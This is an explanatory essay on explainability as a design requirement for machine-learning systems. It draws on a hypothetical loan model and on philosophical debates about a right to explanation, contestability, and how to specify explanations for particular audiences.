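# Explainability as a Design Value in Machine Learning: What It Requires and What It Costs

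## How explainability joined the qualities asked of software

Explainability is a system's capacity to give a stated audience the information it needs to understand a stated aspect of the system. The audience may be the engineer who builds the system, the clerk who works with it, the auditor who checks it, or the person whose loan application it scores. Software engineers class explainability as a quality requirement, also called a non-functional requirement, which concerns how well a system does its work rather than what work it does. Efficiency and interoperability were in that class long before explainability, which joined them around 2019, mostly because of machine learning.

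### How a model becomes opaque

A conventional program is a set of instructions written by people. When a bank's program rejects an applicant, a programmer can find and read the line of code responsible. In machine learning, engineers instead use a computer to search for suitable values for the adjustable numbers in a formula, called parameters. The search uses past cases whose outcomes are known. A bank would use old loans. For each loan, it would have the features (the inputs the model uses, such as income or age) and a record of whether the borrower repaid.

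In a common version of the search, the computer puts the features of one old loan through the formula and gets a probability of repayment, say 0.8. It compares that number with what happened, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0, and squares the gap to get a penalty. The penalty is 0.04 if the borrower repaid and 0.64 if not. The computer averages the penalties over all the old loans, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the average, moves each one a small step in that direction, and repeats the process. After many rounds the average stops falling, and the engineers freeze the parameters and use the resulting formula as the model.

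A low average error on old loans proves little, since a formula with enough parameters can reproduce them. So engineers hold some cases back and test the finished model on those. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) recalls a 1970s project that tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. The modellers fitted their equations to five years of data and tested them on two more. The false alarm rate was too high, and Breiman considers the project a failure.

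No one has to know why the formula works at any point in this procedure. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple arithmetic, can have millions of parameters or far more. An engineer with access can print them all, but no single parameter represents a reason for the score. The effect of an applicant's income on the score depends on the other inputs and on many parameters at once. The parameter values also depend partly on chance. Breiman once fitted a small network 100 times to the same simple data, changing only the random starting values. He got 32 distinct solutions, each with a different picture of how inputs relate to outputs, and all about equally accurate on test data.

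Vogelsang and Borg (2019) point out in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* that reviewing source code, a standard way to check a program, does not work on a machine learning model. Its developers shaped its behaviour through the training data and may never have touched the algorithm's code.

People cannot follow how a black-box model turns inputs into outputs. This can be because the model is complex or because its owner keeps it secret. If a company does not disclose a fairly simple scoring formula, an applicant knows no more about how it works than if it were a neural network.

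### Two ways out, on a four-row example

A hypothetical bank uses a model with two features, debt and length of credit history, to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay. The bank approves applicants whose estimated probability is 0.60 or above.

| Debt | Credit history | Estimated probability of repayment | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 0.80 | Approve |
| High | Long | 0.70 | Approve |
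| Low | Short | 0.75 | Approve |
| High | Short | 0.50 | Refuse |

This model is inherently interpretable, meaning it is simple enough to serve as its own explanation. A loan officer can remember all four rows. Short decision trees, which sort cases through a few yes-or-no questions, are also inherently interpretable, and even a larger tree can be readable. Breiman grew one from Colorado court records to find out why criminal cases took so long, and explained it to the state's judges on an overhead projector. One branch separated off District N, where delays were longer. As Breiman was leaving, he overheard a judge tell a colleague that this confirmed an old suspicion that the people in District N were slacking. The judge had understood the tree but read too much into it, since the branch showed only that District N was slow, and a shortage of courtrooms might have produced the same branch.

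Real lenders use many more inputs. With 30 yes-or-no features, the table would need about a billion rows. If the bank's model has that many inputs and nobody can compress it into something readable, the bank can use a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training.

One main kind is feature attribution, which assigns each feature a share of the credit or blame for an output. The refused applicant's estimate is 0.30 below the best row of the table. High debt alone lowers it by 0.10, and a short history alone lowers it by 0.05. The remaining 0.15 appears only when the two occur together. An attribution method must divide it between the features, and there is more than one defensible way to do so.

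The other main kind is the counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. With low debt, the estimate would have been 0.75, and with a long credit history, it would have been 0.70. Either estimate clears the bank's threshold. Both explanations are true, but an applicant can pay off a debt sooner than she can build ten years of credit history.

Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can describe the model inaccurately. Faithfulness is how closely the two match. A mismatch cannot occur with the four-row table, because the table is both the model and the explanation, although people can still misread it, as the Colorado judge did.

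Explanations also differ in how much they cover. One data scientist whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed distinguished the need to explain a whole model from the need to explain single predictions. The full table explains the whole model. An attribution or a counterfactual explains the prediction for one applicant, and may not show her how the bank treats anyone else.

Writers disagree on how explainability differs from interpretability. Some use "interpretability" for how the technology works and "explainability" for how a system reached a particular result. Many use the words interchangeably. Breiman puts interpretability in brackets after simplicity, as if the two were the same. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) counts models that are interpretable by design as one route to explainability and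 post-hoc methods as the other. The matter was still open when *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) set out to merge the existing definitions and found the term also mixed up with comprehensibility, understandability and transparency. The most useful distinction defines interpretability as how far a person can understand a model's workings from the model itself, and explainability more broadly, to include understanding that comes from post-hoc methods.

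### What machines can test and what needs a reader

Suppose the bank's engineers have three quality requirements to meet. Tests for two of them, efficiency and interoperability, can run with nobody present. Efficiency is how much time and memory the system uses for each result. To test it, the engineers run ten thousand stored applications through the system and measure both. Interoperability is the ability to exchange data with other systems in a form they can use. To test it, the engineers send records to the credit bureau's computers and back, and check that every field keeps its meaning, so that a debt in euros does not arrive as the same number of cents.

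Part of an explainability test can also run without people. A script can confirm that the system prints a reason with every refusal and measure how many milliseconds that takes. It can also test faithfulness by changing an input and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. None of this shows that an applicant understood the reason. Testing that requires showing the text to an applicant, and the result will depend on which applicant it is. Usability depends on people in the same way, so explainability is not unique among quality requirements, but it does differ from the two that engineers most readily reduce to a number or a pass mark.

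Yurrita and colleagues encounter the same difference in their scheme for assessing algorithmic systems against a range of ethical values. They break performance down mainly into measurable quantities, such as error rates and resource consumption. They describe explainability as an interface that makes a system's reasoning comprehensible, but the items they list under it are mostly techniques that developers may apply, and a reader may still not understand the system after a developer has applied them all.

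An explanation's content, as well as its wording, depends on who will read it. *Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) distinguishes ordinary users, who want to learn a system or understand something it has just done, from experts, who want to validate it or trace a fault. In one of the paper's smart-home scenarios, Bob switches on the dishwasher at seven in the evening, but the home's control system blocks it because he once set a rule to save electricity at peak hours. One line on a screen would be enough to explain this to Bob. A technician looking for a fault in the control system would want to see how it ranked Bob's rule against his command, which would not help Bob.

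Explanations can also conflict with other qualities people want from a system. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) reports a literature review which found that explanations could make software more transparent and easier to learn, but could also harm its performance and security and raise the cost of development. Overcomplicated explanations could confuse the users they were meant to help. Explanations can also compromise privacy. Yurrita and colleagues imagine a life insurer whose model draws on medical histories, and point out that some explanation methods compare a new case with cases in the training data. If used carelessly, such a method would cite another person's illness to explain why an applicant was refused.

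Machine learning seems to have changed the relative importance of software qualities. *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), which maps the research on requirements for AI, finds that compatibility and modularity matter less for machine-learning systems than for traditional software, while fairness and transparency matter more.

### From rule lists to a named requirement

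Early AI systems were easier to explain. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, reasoned with rules that its makers had written by hand. Explaining a diagnosis took little extra work, because the system could display the rules it had used. Trained neural networks had no such list of rules, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from them.

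Breiman's 2001 paper describes the change of outlook behind this, dividing statistical work into two cultures. Members of the first assume that a particular kind of random process generated the data, estimate its parameters, and treat those as information about nature. Members of the second treat the process as complex and unknown, and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman estimated that only 2 per cent of statisticians belonged to the second culture. Outside statistics, though, a new community of young computer scientists, physicists and engineers had formed around neural networks and decision trees, and they judged any model by its predictive accuracy.

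Breiman sided with the second culture, accepting that more accurate models are usually less simple. When he described decision trees to a prominent statistician in the late 1970s, the man's first question was "What's the model for the data?" The older culture expected a model to include a readable account of how inputs relate to outputs, though Breiman complained that it was often an account of the wrong thing. The newer culture did not require such an account, and much of the later demand for explainability is an attempt to restore the requirement.

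Governments then took an interest. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced an explainable AI programme to produce models that people could understand and appropriately trust without a great loss of performance. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in the same year, and lawyers began to argue over whether it gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The digital-humanities scholar David Berry sees explainability as a benefit to democratic life as well as a duty that companies owe to customers. He thinks a public that can demand explanations is better able to question and contest the automated systems around it.

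Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must do and how well, took up explainability at their international conference in September 2019. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) suggested that engineers treat explainability as one of a system's quality goals and include it in the same diagram as the others, so that they can spot conflicts early. *Do End-Users Want Explanations?* (Chazette, Karras and Schneider, 2019), presented at the same conference, approached the idea from the users' perspective.

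That year, Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each, and explainability came up as an important quality requirement. One of the four, who built models of creditworthiness and loan losses, said that his team often constrained its models so that it could explain them. He said that this lowered their predictive power, but that customers usually preferred the constrained models. Four interviews cannot establish how common this trade-off was.

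The classification has held up reasonably well since. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, give the usual rationale, that explainability helps make software transparent, accountable and trustworthy. Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024), in *Towards explainability as a functional requirement*, compared the views of lawyers, end users and machine-learning engineers, and want explainability treated instead as a functional requirement, something a system does.

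Explainability can reasonably be classed as either a function or a quality. Giving a refused applicant a list of reasons is a function, and a tester can check whether it happens. Whether the list makes sense to her is a matter of how well the system performs that function. A team that treats explainability as a function may deliver the list and consider the job finished. Treating it as a quality risks setting a vague goal that nobody can check, and *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) still describes explainability as difficult to specify precisely. The line between the two categories is already blurred in machine learning. One of Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees counted a model's predictive power as a functional requirement, though it seems a clear example of a quality.

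### What machine-learning papers said they valued

While requirements engineers were adopting explainability, the most influential machine-learning papers emphasized other qualities, especially performance and efficiency. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every property presented as desirable, annotating more than 3,500 sentences in all. Performance appeared as a value in 96 per cent of the papers and efficiency in 84 per cent, while none mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

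The longer version of the study, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), lists the values for which the annotators had collected at least 20 sentences. The list includes simplicity, robustness, security and privacy, but not interpretability. It does include understanding, but as understanding for researchers, for instance of how a training method affects a model's performance, rather than for the clerk or the loan applicant.

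Machines can measure efficiency without a human audience, but people still choose what to measure and for whom. "Efficient" in these papers could mean fast, cheap, or sparing with data, labels, memory or energy. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15 per cent valued needing few resources. Many presented evidence that efficiency allows larger models or datasets, and none presented evidence that it helps groups with little computing power.

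The study covers only the most cited papers, which are not typical, and skips the years from 2010 to 2017. Judging what a sentence praises is also partly subjective. Paired annotators agreed only moderately on the values in individual papers, though they agreed well on which values were most common overall. These limits are too small to explain the gap between 96 per cent and a handful of sentences. The gap fits Breiman's account of a community that judged its models by their predictions.

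A later study with a wider scope, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), builds on the same method. It lists ten common values drawn from a sample of 100 abstracts, starting with performance, novelty and efficiency. Interpretability is not a separate entry. The closest entries are usability and "understanding", which refers to understanding phenomena and theory.

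## What an explanation is for, and when none is needed

Explanations take work to produce and can reduce accuracy or privacy, so a team should know what an explanation is for before asking for one. At the hypothetical bank, the engineers may want explanations to find faults, the marketing department to reassure customers, and a refused applicant to appeal. Some of these needs may be easier to meet without an explanation.

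### Whether explainability is good in itself

Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2025) question the common assumption that good AI is explainable AI. In *Explanation needs and ethical demands* they treat explainability as a means to four kinds of ends: functional (such as debugging a system), epistemic (such as producing knowledge when scientists use AI in research), economic (such as keeping users satisfied), and ethical, political and legal (such as complying with a statute). On this view, anyone who wants an explanation has to show that it will serve its intended end, and people often skip that step. For example, a bank may add explanations to win its customers' trust, but an honest explanation of a bad model ought to reduce their trust.

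In *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, Colaner (2022) accepts that explanations have these uses but argues that they are also valuable in themselves, because unexplainable systems can be dehumanizing. He gives three arguments, from participation, knowledge and actualization, and considers each sufficient on its own.

We can test such arguments by imagining a case in which an explanation would have no useful consequences. Suppose the bank is right to refuse an applicant, she can't appeal and will never apply for credit again, and nobody else will learn anything from her case. If it is still bad that no one can tell her why she was refused, then explanation has some value beyond its uses.

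One could argue that explanation matters because it lets people participate. On this view, a person who can follow how others reach a decision about her takes some part in it, and giving her only the result treats her as an object to be processed. Treating people as participants would then be part of treating them as people, whether or not they gain anything by it. But the applicant in the imagined case has no say in the decision, and an explanation would only let her watch, not give her one. If having a say is what matters, explanation is a means to it, because people can't have a say without one.

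The argument from knowledge is stronger. It holds that knowing the truth about important events in one's own life is good in itself. Applicants seem to want the truth as well as help in coming to terms with a refusal, since most people would feel cheated if they found out that the bank had made up a soothing explanation. A post-hoc explanation that misdescribes the model would not give them the truth, so it would have none of this value.

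According to the argument from actualization, people develop their capacities by reasoning about their circumstances and acting on their conclusions, and opaque systems leave them less to reason about. This applies to the loan officer too, if his job is reduced to reading out a score. But the argument shows that explanation has intrinsic value only if one also assumes that understanding one's circumstances is part of living well, not just a means to it. An Aristotelian would accept that assumption, while someone who judges a life by how satisfying it feels would reject it.

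Even if Colaner is right, the value he describes exists only where a system deals with people, because an unexplainable machine that sorts gravel does not dehumanize anyone. Other values can also outweigh it, since few patients would give up a more accurate cancer test for one they could understand. The two sides therefore differ less in practice than they seem to. Colaner adds respect for the decision subject to the reasons for explaining, and Alpsancar and her colleagues could include respect among their ethical ends. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) traces the value to reciprocal moral duties between people. On such a view, a bank that expects an applicant to explain her finances would owe her an explanation of its decision.

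### The argument for a right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) makes the most developed case for requiring institutions to explain themselves. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and execute him a year later without telling him the charge. He cannot follow rules he does not know or contest a charge he has not heard. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find no one to explain why.

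Vredenburgh calls what these people lack informed self-advocacy. It includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected afterwards. She argues that there is a right to explanation if informed self-advocacy is an important, widely shared interest that is under threat, explanations protect it better than the alternatives, and the burdens they impose are tolerable.

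She considers the interest important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and the credit system. The people at the top of these institutions make rules for others whose circumstances they do not fully know, and they may abuse their power. The right does not apply where little is at stake.

Evidence of wrongdoing is easier to provide than an explanation, and is sometimes enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs and got none of them. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that the score might reflect the diagnosis, and had enough evidence to file a discrimination complaint without an explanation of the score.

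Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. A woman who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that employers treat credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that they are probably a poor sign of it. She needs to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant before she can dispute its relevance. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to state the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for having that rule. For people planning ahead, she wants information about what causes the outcomes the rule rewards, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. Both differ from an account of how the model computed one applicant's score.

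A simple explanation may be too crude to act on, a detailed one may be too hard to understand, and a personalized one for everybody would be too expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring only high-level descriptions of the rules and giving people free expert help in using them. She points to an Australian welfare algorithm that assumed people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, and so sent false debt notices to many people with seasonal or irregular work. Because the fault was in the general rule, people could correct the mistakes once campaigners had publicized the method, without learning the details of their own cases.

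When a system is too complex for even a high-level description to be accurate, what Vredenburgh requires depends on the stakes. If an institution allocates serious harms or entitlements, she would rule out a procedure that people have no chance of understanding well enough to comply with. If it allocates benefits that people compete for, she would accept a more abstract explanation, as long as it leaves the competitors on a roughly equal footing.

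Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have such a right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right. An explanation that helps people defend themselves must be true and open to independent checking, but these demands conflict with accuracy in fields where decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. An experienced editor, for example, may be good at spotting promising novelists by signs that she cannot list. If her employer makes her write down her criteria and keep to them, she will have to ignore those signs and will probably choose worse. Cordasco and Véliz allow that legality, fairness or trust may still require full explanations in particular settings.

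This objection is serious for hiring and publishing, but much weaker for welfare payments, taxes and criminal charges, where the rules are supposed to exist before anyone applies them. Vredenburgh's case is also strongest in those areas.

### Changing the next decision or overturning the last one

How a decision subject can use an explanation depends on whether she accepts the decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish justification, recourse and contestability. Justification concerns whether it is defensible to use the model at all, for the whole population. Developers and institutions have to establish this, and the public can only rely on experts to have checked. Recourse and contestability concern individuals. Recourse helps a person get a better decision in future and assumes that the original decision was sound. Contestability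 means that she has information she can use to demand that someone revoke a past decision.

According to Huang and Grote, the information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. But she has to find the error herself, and the institution may prefer that she doesn't, since an exposed error could damage trust in it or make it liable.

Much of the technical work on recourse relies on counterfactual explanations, which are easy to generate and understand. Huang and Grote examine several kinds of faulty decision to see whether these explanations also help people contest them.

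In a discrimination case, a counterfactual alone may be enough to demand a review, as when an applicant learns that the company would have interviewed him had he been white, with everything else the same. Behm's counterfactual, that he would have got an interview with a better personality score, would not have been enough. He would also have had to show that his score reflected his illness, and that his illness had little bearing on the job.

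He would also have to receive that counterfactual out of the many that can be true of the same decision. The bank's four-row table produced two for one applicant, and Behm might also have got a job if he had had more experience. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses tell different stories about one crime. Systems built for recourse usually look for the smallest change that would flip the decision and favour things a person can alter, such as debt or qualifications. But the counterfactuals that reveal discrimination concern race, sex or age, which people cannot easily alter. A company could also choose counterfactuals that make it look good.

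The number of tests an auditor must run grows quickly with the number of characteristics. A model might reject a Black woman because she is not a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. An auditor therefore has to test race, sex and both together. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

A different fault occurs when an accurate model is wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue and is right 95 per cent of the time. It rates Yaojun as high risk, and the counterfactual is that it would not have done so if he were not vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which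 pattern the model applied, which gives him grounds for saying that he is among the 5 per cent of cases it gets wrong. Few patients would know enough about diet, anaemia and thalassemia to see this.

Counterfactual explanations are least useful when the fault is in the data. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. Suppose the bank has recorded 50 per cent and the true figure is 30. She will spot the mistake if the bank tells her that it would have approved a ratio below 40, but not if it tells her that a larger deposit would have changed the result, so whether she finds out is a matter of luck. The bank could simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

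Huang and Grote's remedy is to let decision subjects ask the model several questions of their own. Behm could have asked what would have happened if his personality score had been better, and then if he had been of a different race. He knows things about himself that the company does not, and he can skip true but useless answers, such as that a doctorate would have got him the job. The number of queries has to be limited, because unlimited queries may allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. People may therefore need help choosing what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest caseworkers who know the model, the field and the law, and who would know which questions to ask, much as a doctor does when a patient has an unexplained headache.

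This would fix self-serving selection better than any rule about which counterfactual to provide. It would not help Aisha much, since she would need to guess that her ratio was wrong. Huang and Grote also acknowledge drawbacks. Caseworkers need salaries, companies want to protect their business secrets, and people who learn how a model works can game it, which is easier for those who are already well off. They report no trial of the scheme, so it is unclear how many queries a person would need or how often those queries would turn up an error.

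### Relying on a track record

Some philosophers think a system with a good enough record does not have to be explainable. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes their arguments and replies to them. Durán and Jongsma (2021) hold that a doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose recommended by an AI system if the system is reliable. A high test score is not enough to make a system reliable in their sense. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well, but it would still count as unreliable because experts know that face shape does not indicate criminality.

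London (2019) adds that medicine has often used treatments without understanding why they work. If doctors choose a less accurate system because they can follow its reasoning, they will miss some diseases and order some unnecessary tests, which will harm patients. Buijsman compares this view with a familiar one about criminal trials, that a procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough.

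Krishnan (2020) argues that people who demand explanations usually want something else, which they can get directly. A model's reliability gives them grounds for believing its output. To prevent discrimination, they can compare outcomes across groups and correct the model without knowing how it works inside.

Buijsman mainly replies that a model can be accurate while the decisions people make with it are not. In high-risk settings a person usually has the final say. People may ignore a good system or follow a bad one, and he cites experiments in which a more accurate adviser did not lead to better decisions. Explanations could help users tell good advice from bad, and help an organization work out what to change after a mistake. He concedes that current explanations mostly fail to do this. He proposes giving AI a supporting role in which a person can explain the final decision without referring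 to the model. For instance, an opaque system could select tax returns for an inspector, who would then decide each case from the receipts. The inspector could fully explain a penalty to the taxpayer, but not why the system had selected her return.

The argument from reliability has further gaps. As Huang and Grote point out, a model's record is a guide to its future performance only if future cases resemble the ones in the test. A model can also be reliable at predicting the wrong thing. They mention health costs as a poor stand-in for health needs. Someone who is ill but gets little treatment costs little, so a model could forecast her costs perfectly and still rank her as healthy. This shows that testing alone is not enough, but not that anyone must explain individual predictions. The remedy is for the developers to examine what they chose to predict.

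Krishnan is right that statistics are good at detecting discrimination against groups, and that an explanation given to one applicant would rarely reveal it. But Huang and Grote note that a model may perform equally well for all groups and still reject a particular person because of her race. Even for groups, statistics only show where an explanation is needed. Vredenburgh describes how, under US discrimination law, statistical patterns trigger a requirement that the employer justify its hiring practice.

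The case for relying on a track record is strongest where the institution and the person affected by its decision want the same thing and the right answer eventually becomes known. Much of medicine is like this, since a hospital gains nothing by giving the wrong dose. The case is weaker for loans, benefits and jobs, where the two sides have different interests and a person may reasonably ask for more than an assurance that the system is usually right.

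### The charge of a double standard

Huang and Grote associate another objection with Zerilli and colleagues (2019), which is that demanding more explanation from a machine than from a human official is a double standard. Officials cannot always say accurately why they decided as they did, and institutions rarely open their reasoning to the public. The stricter demand on machines may also keep out systems that would do better than the officials.

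Vredenburgh's argument avoids the charge of a double standard because the right to explanation she defends applies to human bureaucracies as well. Institutions, she notes, already have to give reasons in many settings. British guidance on workplace discipline, for example, calls for clear rules and a record of the reasons for any action. She also thinks explanations are often easier to get from an algorithm than from people, which is a reason to expect at least as much from it.

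People sometimes had better explanations before automation than the objection suggests. When Indiana tried out automated decisions on welfare eligibility, people received denial notices that gave the reason as "failure to cooperate". A state senator recalled that people could once phone a caseworker, who would tell them which paper was missing or which line they had forgotten to sign. They did not need the caseworker to describe what went on in her own brain, which she could not have done.

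The double-standard objection succeeds against a demand for a complete account of a model's calculations, since no one can give an equivalent account of a loan officer's thinking. But it does not excuse a bank from giving the reasons a loan officer would have had to give.

### Outputs that someone can check

Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the demand for explainability was misdirected. Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024), in *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI*, summarize his three objections. The first is that the decision needs explaining, not the process behind it. The second is that many systems carry so little risk that no one needs an explanation. The third is that the demand is contradictory for high-risk systems, because people use machine learning precisely where they do not know which factors matter.

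Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi agree with Robbins that explainability is not valuable in itself and that not every system needs it. Unlike Robbins, they do not think that anyone can sort algorithms or decisions into those that need explaining and those that do not, because the need for an explanation depends on the people and practices around the system. Robbins's third objection also looks too strong, because engineers who did not know beforehand which factors matter may still be able to find out afterwards which ones their model relies on.

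The more precise test in Robbins's *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025) is whether someone can verify the output independently. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor will order a biopsy, which gives the doctor control over the diagnosis. Learning that the program reacted to a pattern at the mole's edge would add nothing of ethical value. It might have scientific value, since an unexpected feature could give researchers a hypothesis to test, and the explanation does not need to match the model perfectly for that purpose. Similarly, AlphaGo once played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that seemed strange, but the rest of the game showed that it was brilliant. An explanation would have helped players learn from the move, but nobody needed one to judge it.

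No test can show that someone was the best candidate for a job in the way a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. Even if she performs well, the company may have rejected someone better. People therefore have to judge the considerations behind the choice, which seems to require an explanation. Robbins thinks post-hoc explanations cannot meet this need. A complex model may use patterns that no human words describe. An explanation translates these into familiar features, and people who cannot understand the patterns cannot check whether the translation is accurate. He compares post-hoc explanation to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. He advises avoiding black-box models wherever interpretability is required.

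The distinction is useful, but Robbins draws the line in the wrong place. The biopsy follows only if the program classifies the mole as cancerous. If it classifies a cancerous mole as harmless, the patient may go home, and the error may stay hidden until the cancer has spread. Lending has the opposite problem, because a bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it approves the loan. In both cases, only one of the model's two answers gets checked, and the unchecked answer can do the patient or applicant the most harm.

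Robbins's translation problem also applies more to some explanations than to others. It is a fair worry about feature attributions, which must choose a way to divide credit for an output among the features. It applies less to counterfactuals, which make plain claims about the model's behaviour that anyone with access can check by changing the input and running the model again. Robbins's scepticism is still justified on one point, since this check will not reveal whether an innocent-looking feature such as an address is standing in for race.

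### Deciding whether to ask for an explanation

A team can first identify who wants an explanation and why. It then asks whether testing, an audit or an appeal would serve that purpose better, and requires an explanation only if they would not be enough. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021) adds that starting with the purpose helps determine whether people need an explanation of the whole model or of one prediction, and whether they need it before or after the system goes into use.

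The refused applicant with high debt and a short credit history may want to know whether the bank has her details right. If so, it should show her the record and let her correct it. If she suspects that the bank treats people like her unfairly, an auditor who examines thousands of decisions can find out more reliably than she can from her own, though the bank must then justify any pattern the auditor finds.

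If the applicant wants to overturn the bank's refusal, she needs an appeal to someone with the power to change it, and an explanation, because without one she would have little to say at the appeal. The bank should let her choose some of the queries, for the reasons Huang and Grote give. If she accepts the refusal and wants a loan next year, she needs to know that low debt would have been enough for approval, and neither an audit nor an appeal will help her.

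A hospital considering a classifier that examines photographs of moles wants to know how many cancers it finds. The hospital can measure this directly by testing the classifier on patients like its own, with the same range of skin colours. Once the classifier is in use, biopsies will check the moles it flags, but the hospital needs another check for the moles it passes, such as a second look by a dermatologist or follow-up appointments for a sample of patients. An image that highlights what influenced the classifier's output is worth adding if it helps dermatologists catch more of the cancers the classifier misses, which the hospital would have to test.

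The developers have a better reason to want an explanation. Suppose doctors tend to place a ruler beside moles that worry them, and the classifier has learned to look for rulers. If the test photographs come from the same doctors, its accuracy will look excellent, and an explanation may be the quickest way to discover the problem.

If a classifier flags a patient's mole and her surgeon proposes to remove it after a biopsy, she will want to know why. The biopsy result is reason enough, and she does not need to know anything about the classifier. If the hospital dropped the biopsy and operated on the classifier's output alone, that output would be the only reason the surgeon could give her.

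## Specifying who must understand what, and how well

Once the bank knows which explanations it needs, someone has to write them down as requirements that a tester can check. "The system must be explainable" is too vague, because an engineer could print out the model's parameters and claim to have met it.

### A sentence with five blanks

Köhl and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that explainability is a quality requirement, proposed a template with five blanks: the system, the target group, the context, the aspect, and the thing to be explained (the explanandum). For the loan-scoring system, the bank's engineers might require that refused applicants (target group) reading the decision letter at home (context) understand what would have changed the outcome (aspect) of their own application (explanandum).

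Under the definition behind the template, information counts as an explanation only if any representative member of the target group who takes it in comes to understand the aspect in question. An accurate text is therefore not an explanation if its target readers cannot understand it.

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, illustrate an early version of this definition with a car's navigation system. After receiving a message about an accident, the system routes a driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction, and she wonders why. An engineer could find the reason in the message log, but the log is too long and technical for an average driver. An accident symbol on the map would be enough for her. A spoken explanation would be useless to a deaf driver, so the team has to decide whether the target group includes deaf people. The time available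 also matters, since a person may understand something in an unhurried hour that she could not take in while driving.

However clear a symbol is, some driver will misread it, so Bohlender and Köhl ask only that representative members of the group understand, meaning people with its typical knowledge and abilities. A careless team may test people who don't represent the group. If the bank tests its letter on graduate trainees at head office, the letter will probably pass, but the bank will have learned little about whether the people it refuses would understand it. The specification should say how to choose the representatives, for instance by drawing them from last year's refused applicants.

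Teams can also choose the wrong group to explain a model to. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) found that developers tend to think of explanations as statements that help them debug a model, which are less useful to a person who wants to challenge a decision. They suggest paying more attention to advocates who support such people. An advocate handles many cases, so she would want to know how the model works in general and where it goes wrong, as well as what happened to a particular client.

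### Four words that people run together

*In Terms of Explainability*, the August 2026 attempt to merge the existing definitions, distinguishes four abilities of a system. Comprehensibility is the ability to present information in a format people can take in. Interpretability is the ability to give that information a meaning in terms they know. This is looser than the usual sense, in which people can read a model's workings from the model itself. Explainability is the ability to provide information that helps a person understand the system, and understandability is the ability to make that person understand it.

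The definitions overlap, but they help to identify what is wrong with a letter. A letter is not comprehensible if the applicant cannot read the language it is written in. It is not interpretable if she can read "revolving utilization: 83%" but does not know that this means she has used most of her credit limit. A letter about the bank's commitment to responsible lending may be clear, but it does not explain why she was refused. A letter can also avoid all these faults and still leave her wrongly believing that she was refused because of her income.

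*In Terms of Explainability* also relaxes Köhl and colleagues' requirement that an explanation make the reader understand. It requires only that the explanation contribute to the reader's understanding, because explaining usually takes several exchanges. It adds that the information must be provably correct and the contribution measurable.

Of these changes, "contributes" sets a low standard. A letter that helped one reader in a hundred would meet it, so the team still has to decide how much help is enough. "Provably correct" is much harder to satisfy, since the bank can prove that its model would have approved the applicant with less debt, but not that she would then have repaid the loan. The paper acknowledges that a model of a system's surroundings can never be completely correct, and it supports the new conditions only with two traffic scenarios of its own. The conditions are best read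 as a proposal to keep false or untested explanations from counting.

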